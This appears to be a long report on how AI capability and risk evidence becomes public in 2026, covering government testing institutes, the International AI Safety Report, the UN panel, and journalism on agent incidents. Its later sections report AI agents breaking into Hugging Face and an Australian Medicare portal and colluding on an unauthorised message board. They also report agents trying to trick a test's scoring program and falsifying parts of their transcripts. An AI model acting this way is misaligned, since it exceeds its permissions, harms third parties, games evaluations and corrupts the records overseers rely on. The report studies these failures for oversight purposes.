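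In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so evaluators can see what they can do when they don't refuse. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

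Only a small part of this work is public. NIST lists evaluations of several DeepSeek models, and CAISI has since published assessments of two other Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and, with AISI, Kimi K3. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was behind the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. CAISI's public evaluations thus seem more informative about Chinese models than about American ones, even though CAISI has privileged access to the American models.

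### Can companies withdraw, and can ministers interfere?

The companies could end their voluntary cooperation with AISI or CAISI. So far the arrangements have grown, and the companies benefit from them, because government testers can draw on classified knowledge and may find a weakness before criminals do. If a company withdrew, AISI could still test its released models as a customer, which is all that Whittlestone and Clark had wanted. But AISI would lose the early warning it gets from testing models before release, and it would probably learn nothing about models that the company uses only internally. A legal duty to disclose test results would make AISI less dependent on voluntary cooperation, but would not by itself give it a model to test.

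A tester that relies on goodwill might also soften its findings, but there is some evidence that AISI doesn't. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had, which was embarrassing for a company that gives it access. But outsiders have no way to know about any findings that AISI decided not to publish.

There are good reasons to keep some material secret. A published list of dangerous tasks could help an attacker, and developers could train models on it. Officials can also act on a finding before the public sees it. But errors in private tasks can go unnoticed for a long time, as they did in FrontierMath. The case for secrecy is weaker for the February cyber estimate, because a doubling time gives little help to an attacker. Publishing it immediately would have given businesses three more months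 to prepare. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the US government did not answer when asked whether it would publish the assessments that CAISI supports for federal purchasing.

Ministers can influence what a government unit studies. When Lutnick renamed the US institute CAISI, he said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and CAISI later renegotiated its agreements with companies to reflect his directives. But according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the unit's main tasks stayed more or less the same. AISI also continued to study alignment, safeguards and AI's effects on users after "Safety" in its name became "Security".

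Whittlestone and Clark recommended that governments set the objectives for measurement so that the results would be useful for policy, an arrangement that carries the risk of interference. There is some sign that it works in the UK. AISI tracks AI's cyber progress to help governments prepare, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which then advises businesses. AISI is therefore connected to people who can act on its findings, although this does not show that the findings changed any particular decision.

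Political direction probably does less damage to individual test results than to the choice of which models and risks to test and which findings to publish. It also limits who will accept the results. A British minister may trust AISI's figures more than a company's, but the Chinese government is unlikely to accept an assessment of Chinese models from an American unit whose mandate calls them adversary systems.

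## Expert panels backed by governments: the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Governments that would reject each other's test results may still accept a survey of the evidence if they helped choose who wrote or reviewed it. Two efforts now take this approach. The International AI Safety Report is a yearly survey by Bengio and colleagues, with advisers from 29 countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a United Nations (UN) body with 40 members appointed by the General Assembly. Both mainly summarise what others have published, including results from METR and Epoch AI.

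### How the Safety Report is made

World leaders asked for the International AI Safety Report in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India later that month. The second edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing by the think tank BISI.

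More than 30 people write the report under two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and over 100 experts contribute. A few of them also work for other trackers. Anson Ho, for example, is at Epoch AI, and Nestor Maslej of Stanford has edited the AI Index. Agreement between the Safety Report and one of those sources is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

Specialists review early drafts on their own subjects. A combined draft then goes to the Expert Advisory Panel (the governments' group) and a group of senior researchers. About 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also send comments. The writers adopt the comments they think appropriate. Bengio has final responsibility, and no government or company can remove a sentence.

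Each of the 29 countries nominated one member of the advisory panel, as did the European Union (EU), the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. China is one of the 29, but the United States is not. In July 2025, the panel's official page, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, still gave the number of countries as 30. Panel members give only technical feedback, but they also undertake to promote the findings at home.

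From the start of the project, the writers have had rules for handling disagreement. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), they should work towards consensus, but also explain where and why experts disagree. If differences remain, they can note the dissenting views. The writers make no policy recommendations. This makes the report easier for governments to accept, since a minister can agree that a risk exists without committing to a law against it, but it leaves the minister's staff to work out what to do.

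AISI and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, provide the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, and the British state owns the copyright. The British government therefore supports much of the work, although Bengio and colleagues state that the writers had full discretion over the content. The report marks references from AI companies with an asterisk, so readers can see which claims may be companies' reports about themselves.

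The second edition's cut-off date was the end of November 2025, about two months before publication, which is a short gap for a document with this much review. Even so, Bengio and colleagues write that nobody maintains a comprehensive and continuously updated synthesis of AI capabilities, and they call existing reviews, including their own, "static snapshots".

### Key Updates and living reviews

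The first edition began to go out of date within months. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained why they were not waiting for the second in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published that October. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, had been new and of uncertain importance in January, but by October millions of people used them every day. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25%. The 50% time horizon had grown from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August, which implies a doubling time of four and a half months or less.

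The evidence on risk had also changed, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each released models with extra safeguards as a precaution against their use for weapons. An official who relied on the January edition that summer would not have known about these changes.

The authors' remedy was the Key Update, a much shorter report on part of the field. The first covered capabilities and what they imply for risk. The second, in November 2025, covered technical safeguards and risk management. The authors say the first update kept the full report's standards, its expert input and its backing from 30 countries and the three international bodies. The narrower scope reduced the work, because a short text on one subject needs fewer specialists and leaves less to argue over. But a reader who wanted the complete picture in December 2025 had to combine three documents and work out which parts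 of the oldest one no longer held.

It is unclear whether any Key Update has followed the second edition, but people were still using the February text months later. In September 2026, the Kenyan newspaper The Standard covered a launch of the edition at Daystar University. Its article, *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, repeats the figure of at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, although the UN panel had by then reported more than a billion weekly users of conversational AI. The older figure is still true as a minimum, but it gives Kenyan readers too low an estimate of how widely the technology is used.

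Medicine has a more thorough solution, the living review, which researchers revise as new studies appear instead of replacing it with a new edition. The reviewers first choose a question, such as whether a drug reduces deaths from a disease, and decide which kinds of study to include. They then search for new studies on a schedule, often every month. When they find one that qualifies, they add its results to the pooled calculation and publish the updated review.

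A Key Update differs from this because it is a separate document and leaves the edition it updates unchanged. The medical method would also be hard to copy in full. Trials of a drug measure the same treatment and usually the same outcome, so a new trial makes the existing estimate more precise. In AI, the model in last year's study may no longer be on sale, and researchers may have replaced the benchmark, so a new result often answers a different question.

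Some parts of the Safety Report could still be updated between editions. The number of users, the longest time horizon and the list of companies with safety frameworks are short, clearly defined entries that an editor could revise each month without reconvening 100 experts. The chapters on what the evidence means for labour markets or human autonomy could wait for the next edition.

### How one forecast aged

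In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that if the existing trend continued, AI systems could complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The 2027 forecast seems to have come true two days after publication, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR later put that model's 50% time horizon at 11 hours and 59 minutes.

Bengio and colleagues' forecast starts from tasks that take a person 30 minutes, which systems could complete about 80% of the time, and assumes that this task length doubles every seven months. METR's 12 hours is for a 50% success rate, so the two columns below are not directly comparable.

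| | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Best systems, as described in the second edition | Just over 2 hours | 25 to 30 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | A little over 1 hour |
| Claude Mythos Preview, on METR's chart from May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| The edition's forecast for 2027 | None | Several hours |

At the 80% level, Opus 4.6 was still well short of several hours. Mythos Preview reached three hours in May, which is at the low end of "several". The following calculation shows when the forecast's own trend would have reached that point:

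186 minutes / 30 minutes = 6.2, or about 2.6 doublings, and 2.6 × 7 months ≈ 18 months.

Eighteen months from the cut-off date is about June 2027, so the result came roughly a year early. METR had changed its task suite in the meantime, which may explain some of the difference. The new suite raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If it raised 80% horizons by half, the starting point would be 45 minutes and the trend would reach three hours in early 2027, still about nine months after METR's result.

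The forecast was reasonable given the evidence the writers had. They report that the length of tasks AI systems could complete had risen from under 10 minutes to about half an hour within a year, which fits a doubling time of about seven months. METR published its estimates of a shorter doubling time on 29 January 2026, five days before the edition came out and two months after its cut-off date. A paragraph in a summer Key Update could have corrected the forecast.

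Another forecast had a flaw that no cut-off date could have prevented. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that models would score 75% on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath by 2030. If the errors that Epoch AI later found were as common among these problems as in Tiers 1–3 as a whole, even a perfect model would have fallen well short of 75%. The advisers from 29 countries had no realistic way of noticing this flaw in the report's source, because the problems are private.

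Statements of consensus also go out of date. In their February summary of what most experts agree AI cannot do, Bengio and colleagues include solving mathematics and science problems that require new insight. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #190*. Mathematicians will need time to check them, and may disagree about how much insight they required. But most experts probably would not agree on the February statement now.

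### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its panel by consensus in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General chose 40 of them for their expertise, with attention to geography, gender and the balance between rich and poor countries. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

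The members include two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian, and no country may have more than two. They serve for three years, according to *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. They sit as individuals, not as delegates, and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. In March they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

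Bengio therefore leads both bodies. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are also senior advisers to the Safety Report. The overlap saves effort and helps the bodies divide the work. The second edition of the Safety Report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly because the UN panel would cover these wider questions. But the overlap also means that when the same warning appears in both reports, it does not come from two unconnected groups.

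The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, just under four months after its first meeting. The report represents "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it. The panel is meant to record disagreements as well as consensus and, like the Safety Report, not to prescribe policy. Its remit excludes military uses of AI.

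The panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months for time horizons, which covers both METR's newer and older estimates. That range is more current than the Safety Report's figure of seven months, but less convenient for planning.

The report's first readers were diplomats attending the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN member states created by the same resolution as the panel. The Dialogue, which cannot make binding rules, held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegates had the report for five days before the session, which is little time for a small country without AI specialists to prepare a position. The panel's next annual report is for the second session, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

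Between annual reports, the panel can publish thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. The first, published on 21 September 2026, was about AI agents that had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. The brief drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and earlier research. METR's investigation had come out on 26 August, so 40 experts from around the world agreed on an assessment in under four weeks.

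They could do this partly because they skipped the last stages of production and released the brief as an "advance unedited version". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promises on the brief's web page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, to post updated versions at the same address, with earlier ones listed below. If the panel keeps that promise, the brief will come closer to a living review than anything in the Safety Report series.

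Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the panel's working groups produce reports twice a year and extra ones on urgent topics, and release each first as a preliminary draft. The panel has adopted the extra reports and, in this case, the early draft, but its main report is still annual.

The brief also shows how two consensus documents can appear to contradict each other. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk. In the September press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it had come together in a real system.

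The two documents differ partly because they define loss of control differently. The February Safety Report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The UN brief uses the term when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The incident ended, so it does not meet the February definition, but it is a good example of agents that their developer could not reliably constrain. Even so, the February sentence now seems too reassuring, and an official who consulted the Safety Report in October would still have found it.

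### Whose evidence the panel uses

The preliminary report drew criticism within days. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published in Tech Policy Press, points out that the panel treats AI companies' assessments of their own products as a structural weakness, yet relies on the same kind of evidence without explaining how it corrects for this. The article argues that a panel's independence depends on whose evidence it accepts as well as on who its members and donors are.

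This objection is fair, and the Safety Report's asterisks would be an easy first step towards meeting it. One of the critics' examples, the doubling time for the length of tasks that agents can complete, is weaker. That estimate matches the work of METR, which does not build models, although it depends on companies for access to some of them.

The critics also find it unclear why the panel focuses so much on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and less on the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They note that this focus matches the research interests of some prominent members, though they do not doubt anyone's integrity. The panel's executive summary does begin its account of risks with existing harms, including sexual abuse images and deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced users' beliefs. Human rights, culture and child safety also have their own chapters. However, the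 panel's first brief was about loss of control, the subject most closely associated with its co-chair.

### The comparison with the climate panel

The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that the UN panel has often been compared to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Both are UN bodies that assess published research, draw experts from every region and aim to inform policy without prescribing it.

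The UN's AI panel and the IPCC differ most in what governments do before the findings are published. The IPCC's members are governments, whose delegates approve its summary for policymakers line by line before publication. Nobody in the UN system reviews or approves the AI panel's findings, and the AI panel's secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

A government that has approved a climate report line by line in a formal session will find it awkward to reject a sentence from it in a negotiation. No government has approved any of the AI panel's report, so any of them can easily ignore it. But line-by-line approval takes time and gives reluctant states a chance to weaken the text. Governments might have taken months to approve a brief on an incident that embarrassed a leading American company, if they approved it at all.

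An even more important difference is that AI changes much faster than the climate. The IPCC publishes a full assessment every six or seven years. The world warms by about 0.2 °C a decade, so a seven-year-old assessment understates the warming by around 0.14 °C and is still a sound basis for policy. An AI measure that doubles every seven months grows about 4,000-fold in seven years. An AI panel that copied the IPCC's procedure would therefore produce well-supported descriptions of systems no longer in use.

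Climate scientists also have long public records of temperature, sea level and emissions, and anyone can check the main ones. Much of the corresponding evidence on AI belongs to a few companies. The UN panel can interpret what those companies disclose but cannot require them to disclose more.

### Other regular surveys

Besides Stanford's AI Index, two other well-known surveys have no government mandate. Nathan Benaich of Air Street Capital publishes one of them, the *State of AI Report*, each October. His firm invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in the industry's success. Mowshowitz complains in one line of his newsletter that the report "isn't what it used to be", but he gives too little detail to judge whether he is right.

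The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is another Stanford project. It convenes a new panel of experts every five years to reflect on the direction of the field. Its first two reports appeared in 2016 and 2021.

| Account | How often | Who writes it | Cut-off date or period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Yearly, with two Key Updates in 2025 | Over 30 writers, with advisers from 29 countries and three international bodies | End of November 2025 for the February 2026 edition |
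| UN panel | Yearly, plus thematic briefs | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | Up to publication in July 2026, by the panel's own description |
| AI Index | Yearly | Staff and advisers at Stanford HAI | Varies by dataset; 12 February 2026 for the 2026 model counts |
| *State of AI Report* | Yearly | Benaich and his team | Roughly the year before each October edition |
| AI100 | Every five years | A new panel of experts each time | Roughly the five years before each edition |

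Four of the five reports are annual, though the groups that write them range from a small investment firm to a worldwide panel. This suggests that the need for consensus doesn't explain the yearly schedule. A yearly edition suits funders, summits and the press, and even a small team needs months to gather so much material. AI100 has a longer cycle, so anyone who relied on it at the start of 2026 had an account written before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

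### What agreement costs

Scientists can evidently agree quickly when they write less, label the result as preliminary and don't need governments to approve it. The UN panel agreed on a report in four months and a brief in weeks, although it had no staff history, no earlier edition to revise and members on every inhabited continent. Planning for the Safety Report's second edition began a year before it came out, which gives some support to the usual argument that consensus causes delay. Broad outside review takes longer, but it is also the stage most likely to catch errors.

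Dilution is harder to measure. The Safety Report's account of the years to 2030 might look like an example. It uses four OECD scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates until AI matches people in most intellectual work. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and report little agreement on which is most likely, so a minister could reasonably complain that the account rules out almost nothing.

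However, the experts do disagree, and a text that hid this would be worse. Bengio and colleagues also give numbers where they have them. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, six years of AI progress would happen in two. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among skilled general forecasters. The four scenarios would have been much more useful with similar estimates, which the rules on consensus did not prevent.

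Despite these drawbacks, the panels reach readers whom no newsletter or research group could reach. The UN panel reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A survey reviewed by its own nominee may be the best account such a country can get. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a page updated in June 2026, summarises the findings and names Australia's representative and four Australian contributors, so officials there who doubt a claim know whom to ask.

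There is less evidence that the reports change decisions. On the day the UN brief came out, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control, and Secretary-General António Guterres issued a statement supporting the panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The timing helped the brief and the declaration get attention. But diplomats must have negotiated the declaration before then, so the brief is unlikely to have caused it.

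Weak US support also reduces the panels' legitimacy, because American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. China has a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel, but the United States has none, and it voted against the UN panel's members. In September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82* reports. The scientific panels have no control over AI, but a government that objects to international oversight has little reason to strengthen a body that supplies evidence for it.

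American companies have been more willing to take part than their government, and five of the largest AI developers commented on the Safety Report's draft. Their participation makes factual errors about their products less likely, but it does not oblige them to tell the writers anything they have not already published.

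## Journalism and disclosure: how the agent incidents of 2026 became known

The UN panel could publish its September brief quickly because other people had already made the facts public. During 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accessed external computer systems without permission, in several cases during the companies' own tests. Reporters had to wait for a victim, a company or an insider to come forward.

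### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, which the company disclosed on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face had detected the intrusion earlier that week and concluded that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out from start to finish. When it published the notice, the company was still assessing the damage and did not know whose agent it was.

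OpenAI did not know either, according to its technical report of 26 August. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, but staff did not connect it with the breach. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the breach, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

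On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its models were responsible and that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August report only partly supports the claim of internal discovery. OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong in their own systems, but they needed Hugging Face's records to confirm the link.

Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), one of the first reports in a large outlet, appeared on 20 July, when the public still did not know whose agent it was. An OECD incident monitor has an entry from the same day, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026). After OpenAI's announcement, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* compared the two companies' accounts, which differed on how the agents had got in. OpenAI had not disclosed which data the agents reached or how long they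 had access.

The public learned of the breach, which the victim could see, within five days of its start, but the earlier warning signs inside OpenAI took much longer to become public. OpenAI described them on 5 August in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) arranges them by date. Agents first misused one of OpenAI's internal systems on 8 May, 89 days before the talk. An outage on 4 July prompted a security investigation and a pause in some tests, but OpenAI allowed experiments to restart on 7 July, four days before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

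### The Australian Medicare portal

The second case involved no such prompt notice. On 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the fullest timeline. It draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

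By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach on 19 September. He announced it to reporters in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia).

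In Australian dates, the delay between the breach and the announcement breaks down as follows:

97 days = 54 (until OpenAI had recorded it) + 29 (until it told the agency) + 14 (until the government told the public).

The first 54 days are partly understandable, since OpenAI had to find one incident among billions of runs. The next 29 are harder to defend. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts". But the weakness remained open the whole time, and the agency, unaware of it, could not fix it. OpenAI could have sent a short warning before finishing its investigation.

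Albanese complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

The government was also slow to publish. On 18 September, ministerial staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to release nothing without mutual agreement. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the government body with the most obvious interest in the case, had still heard nothing the next day. A ministerial aide suggested telling it soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised." A victim can evidently disclose faster, since Hugging Face had published its notice within days of detecting an intrusion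 and before it knew the full damage.

### Four incidents, measured in days

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest test to April. Google's case dates from May. The company confirmed it around 19 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it.

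The figures in brackets are days since the event began. Only the month is known for Anthropic and Google, so the lag is a range. Medicare dates are Australian.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | First press report | Independent account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July (at most 5); OpenAI on 20 July (9) | 16 July, by the victim (5) | 20 July at the latest (9) | 26 August (46) |
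| Medicare portal (OpenAI's agent) | 19 June | OpenAI by 12 August (at most 54) | 10 September to the agency (83); 24 September to the public (97) | 24 September (97) | None known; official documents on 23 November (157) |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | From April | Unclear | 30 July (91–120) | 31 July (92–121) | None known |
| Google's case | May | Unclear | About 19 September (111–141) | Shortly before Google's confirmation | None known |

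In the first three cases, the press reported the incident within four days of public disclosure, so faster journalism would have shortened the total lag only slightly. Most of the lag came before anyone outside the company knew about the incident.

These lags probably understate the usual delay, because the table can include only incidents that have already become public. An incident that takes a year to come out is not in the table yet, and some may never come out. Google's case might have stayed unknown without the Wall Street Journal's report.

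The victims of the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches were the first to report them publicly. OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers and provided most of the internal history. Reporters added facts that the companies had left out. On 28 July, for example, OpenAI wrote that its agents had also used accounts on four outside services during the attack, but did not name the services. Reuters identified a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, as one of the affected parties, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI's August report named Modal but still called another affected platform "Organization 1".

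### METR's investigation

The only substantial outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, but invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. They published on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI accepted responsibility.

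The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigation also changed the accepted explanation of why the agents attacked. In July, OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in to get the solutions to a cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026) also reported on 29 July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Some agents did look for solutions, so the July explanation was partly right. Correcting it required access to the agents' reasoning.

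OpenAI decided what the investigators could study. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists what was out of scope, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check it. Although the two documents came out on the same day, METR's does not independently support most of OpenAI's.

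OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report other than the general terms of the work. METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

METR's staff also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. They write that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Air-accident investigators do not face this problem, because airlines cannot refuse an investigation.

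The evidence had weaknesses. The investigators did not have time to read all the text, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they studied. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out. The attacking agents had also falsified small parts of more than 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications that METR found were easy to spot.

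The broad findings are probably still sound, since the large number of messages is strong evidence that the agents cooperated. Individual anecdotes and exact proportions are less reliable.

Weeks before publishing, METR had called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's work, The Decoder reported. METR has some stake in the proposal, since it would be an obvious candidate to do this work. The Medicare case is still a good argument for the proposal, because the public knows far less about what that agent did and why.

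### Reporters who check claims of progress

Journalists can also correct the impression a company's announcement gives. For example, on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI-designed features to manage the model's context. OpenAI claimed that Astra had saturated the benchmark.

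*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (The Next Web, 2026) explained the difference between the two scores. This mattered because Astra's standard score, 62.7%, is the one to compare with other models' scores, and a reader who saw only 99.9% would have thought the benchmark was solved. The headline slightly overstates the harness's role. Astra's standard score was still about twice the 30.16% that ARC Prize had recorded for Claude Opus 5 in July, so the model had clearly improved as well.

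Reporting the second example required interviews more than technical knowledge. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times looked into the claim in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). A research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

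Both statements can be true, since a model that builds on four years of other people's work may still help. But the Copenhagen group's account makes the result much weaker evidence that AI can do science alone. A reporter brought this out by asking the scientists what they had already known, which no benchmark could have shown. The article appeared by the end of the month.

### Who pays for specialist journalism

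General news outlets have few reporters with the time to follow harnesses and company safety policies, so specialist publications do part of this work. One of these, The Information, covers the technology business and earns most of its revenue from subscriptions. It has a strong reason to find exclusive stories, because its readers can get company announcements elsewhere for free. But many officials and members of the public will never see the full articles.

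Transformer, which reported on METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, covers AI policy and safety. It belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that also pays for reporters to work in other newsrooms. Tarbell's backers have included Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's main funder. Coefficient Giving takes the risks of advanced AI seriously and supports work on AI policy, so it has an interest in how the press covers the subject.

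Critics of this arrangement argue that a funder can influence coverage without interfering in any article, because paying for more reporters on AI risk leads to more stories about it. Tarbell replies that its funders have no say in editorial decisions. This answers the concern about individual stories better than the concern about which subjects get covered.

It is somewhat reassuring that Transformer published *Against the METR graph*, which attacks a measure often cited by people who expect rapid and dangerous progress. Subscriptions also influence coverage, because a publication that depends on investors and executives will naturally write more about deals than about harm to people who do not subscribe. Anyone tracking AI progress is therefore better off reading publications with different backers.

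### How far coverage follows company announcements

The best-known study of industry's influence on AI news coverage is Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), from the Reuters Institute at Oxford. It examined 760 articles from six British news outlets and found that nearly 60% concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. About a third of the people and organisations cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study predates ChatGPT and covers one country, so its figures may not describe coverage today or elsewhere.

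The Hugging Face breach suggests that the pattern continues, at least for incidents. The two Axios articles, the two Fortune articles, the articles in The Record and The Hacker News, and Willison's timeline all followed a publication by OpenAI or Hugging Face. These seven items are not a representative sample, but they show how little a reporter could learn about the breach before a company published something.

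Reporters depended on the companies for information but did more than repeat their claims. The Record compared two companies' accounts and listed what was missing, and Axios drew attention to the missed warnings described in OpenAI's 37-page report about itself. However, reporters could not check the underlying logs. If OpenAI had left a warning sign out of its report, they would have needed a source inside the company to find it.

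### Dated stories and maintained accounts

Axios' article of 20 July reports that an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, but not whose agent it was. Fortune's article of 29 July explains the motive for the attack, but without METR's later finding. Neither omission was careless. Newspapers correct mistakes, but they rarely rewrite an accurate story when new facts come out. They publish another story, and readers have to find it and work out what it changes.

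Small simplifications can also spread. Fortune (2026) reported on 26 August that OpenAI had limited the outside investigation to events between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt's summary gives the same dates. But a footnote in METR's full report gives 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The difference bears on whether the investigators were allowed to examine the warning signs from late June.

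OpenAI's announcement of 21 July comes closer to a maintained account. The company added dated updates above the original text on 28 and 29 July. In one, it explains that the "pre-release model" in the original was an internal prototype that it never meant to release. Readers can see both versions and when the description changed. A personal blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, tracks several such revisions and argues that they do not show a failure of reporting, though silent changes would. This is right, but OpenAI, whose agents caused the breach, decides what appears on its page.

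Willison's timeline shows that a useful summary can take little work. He published it two days after OpenAI's talk, and it puts two months of events in an order that a non-specialist can follow. However, it is a dated post that appeared almost three weeks before METR's findings.

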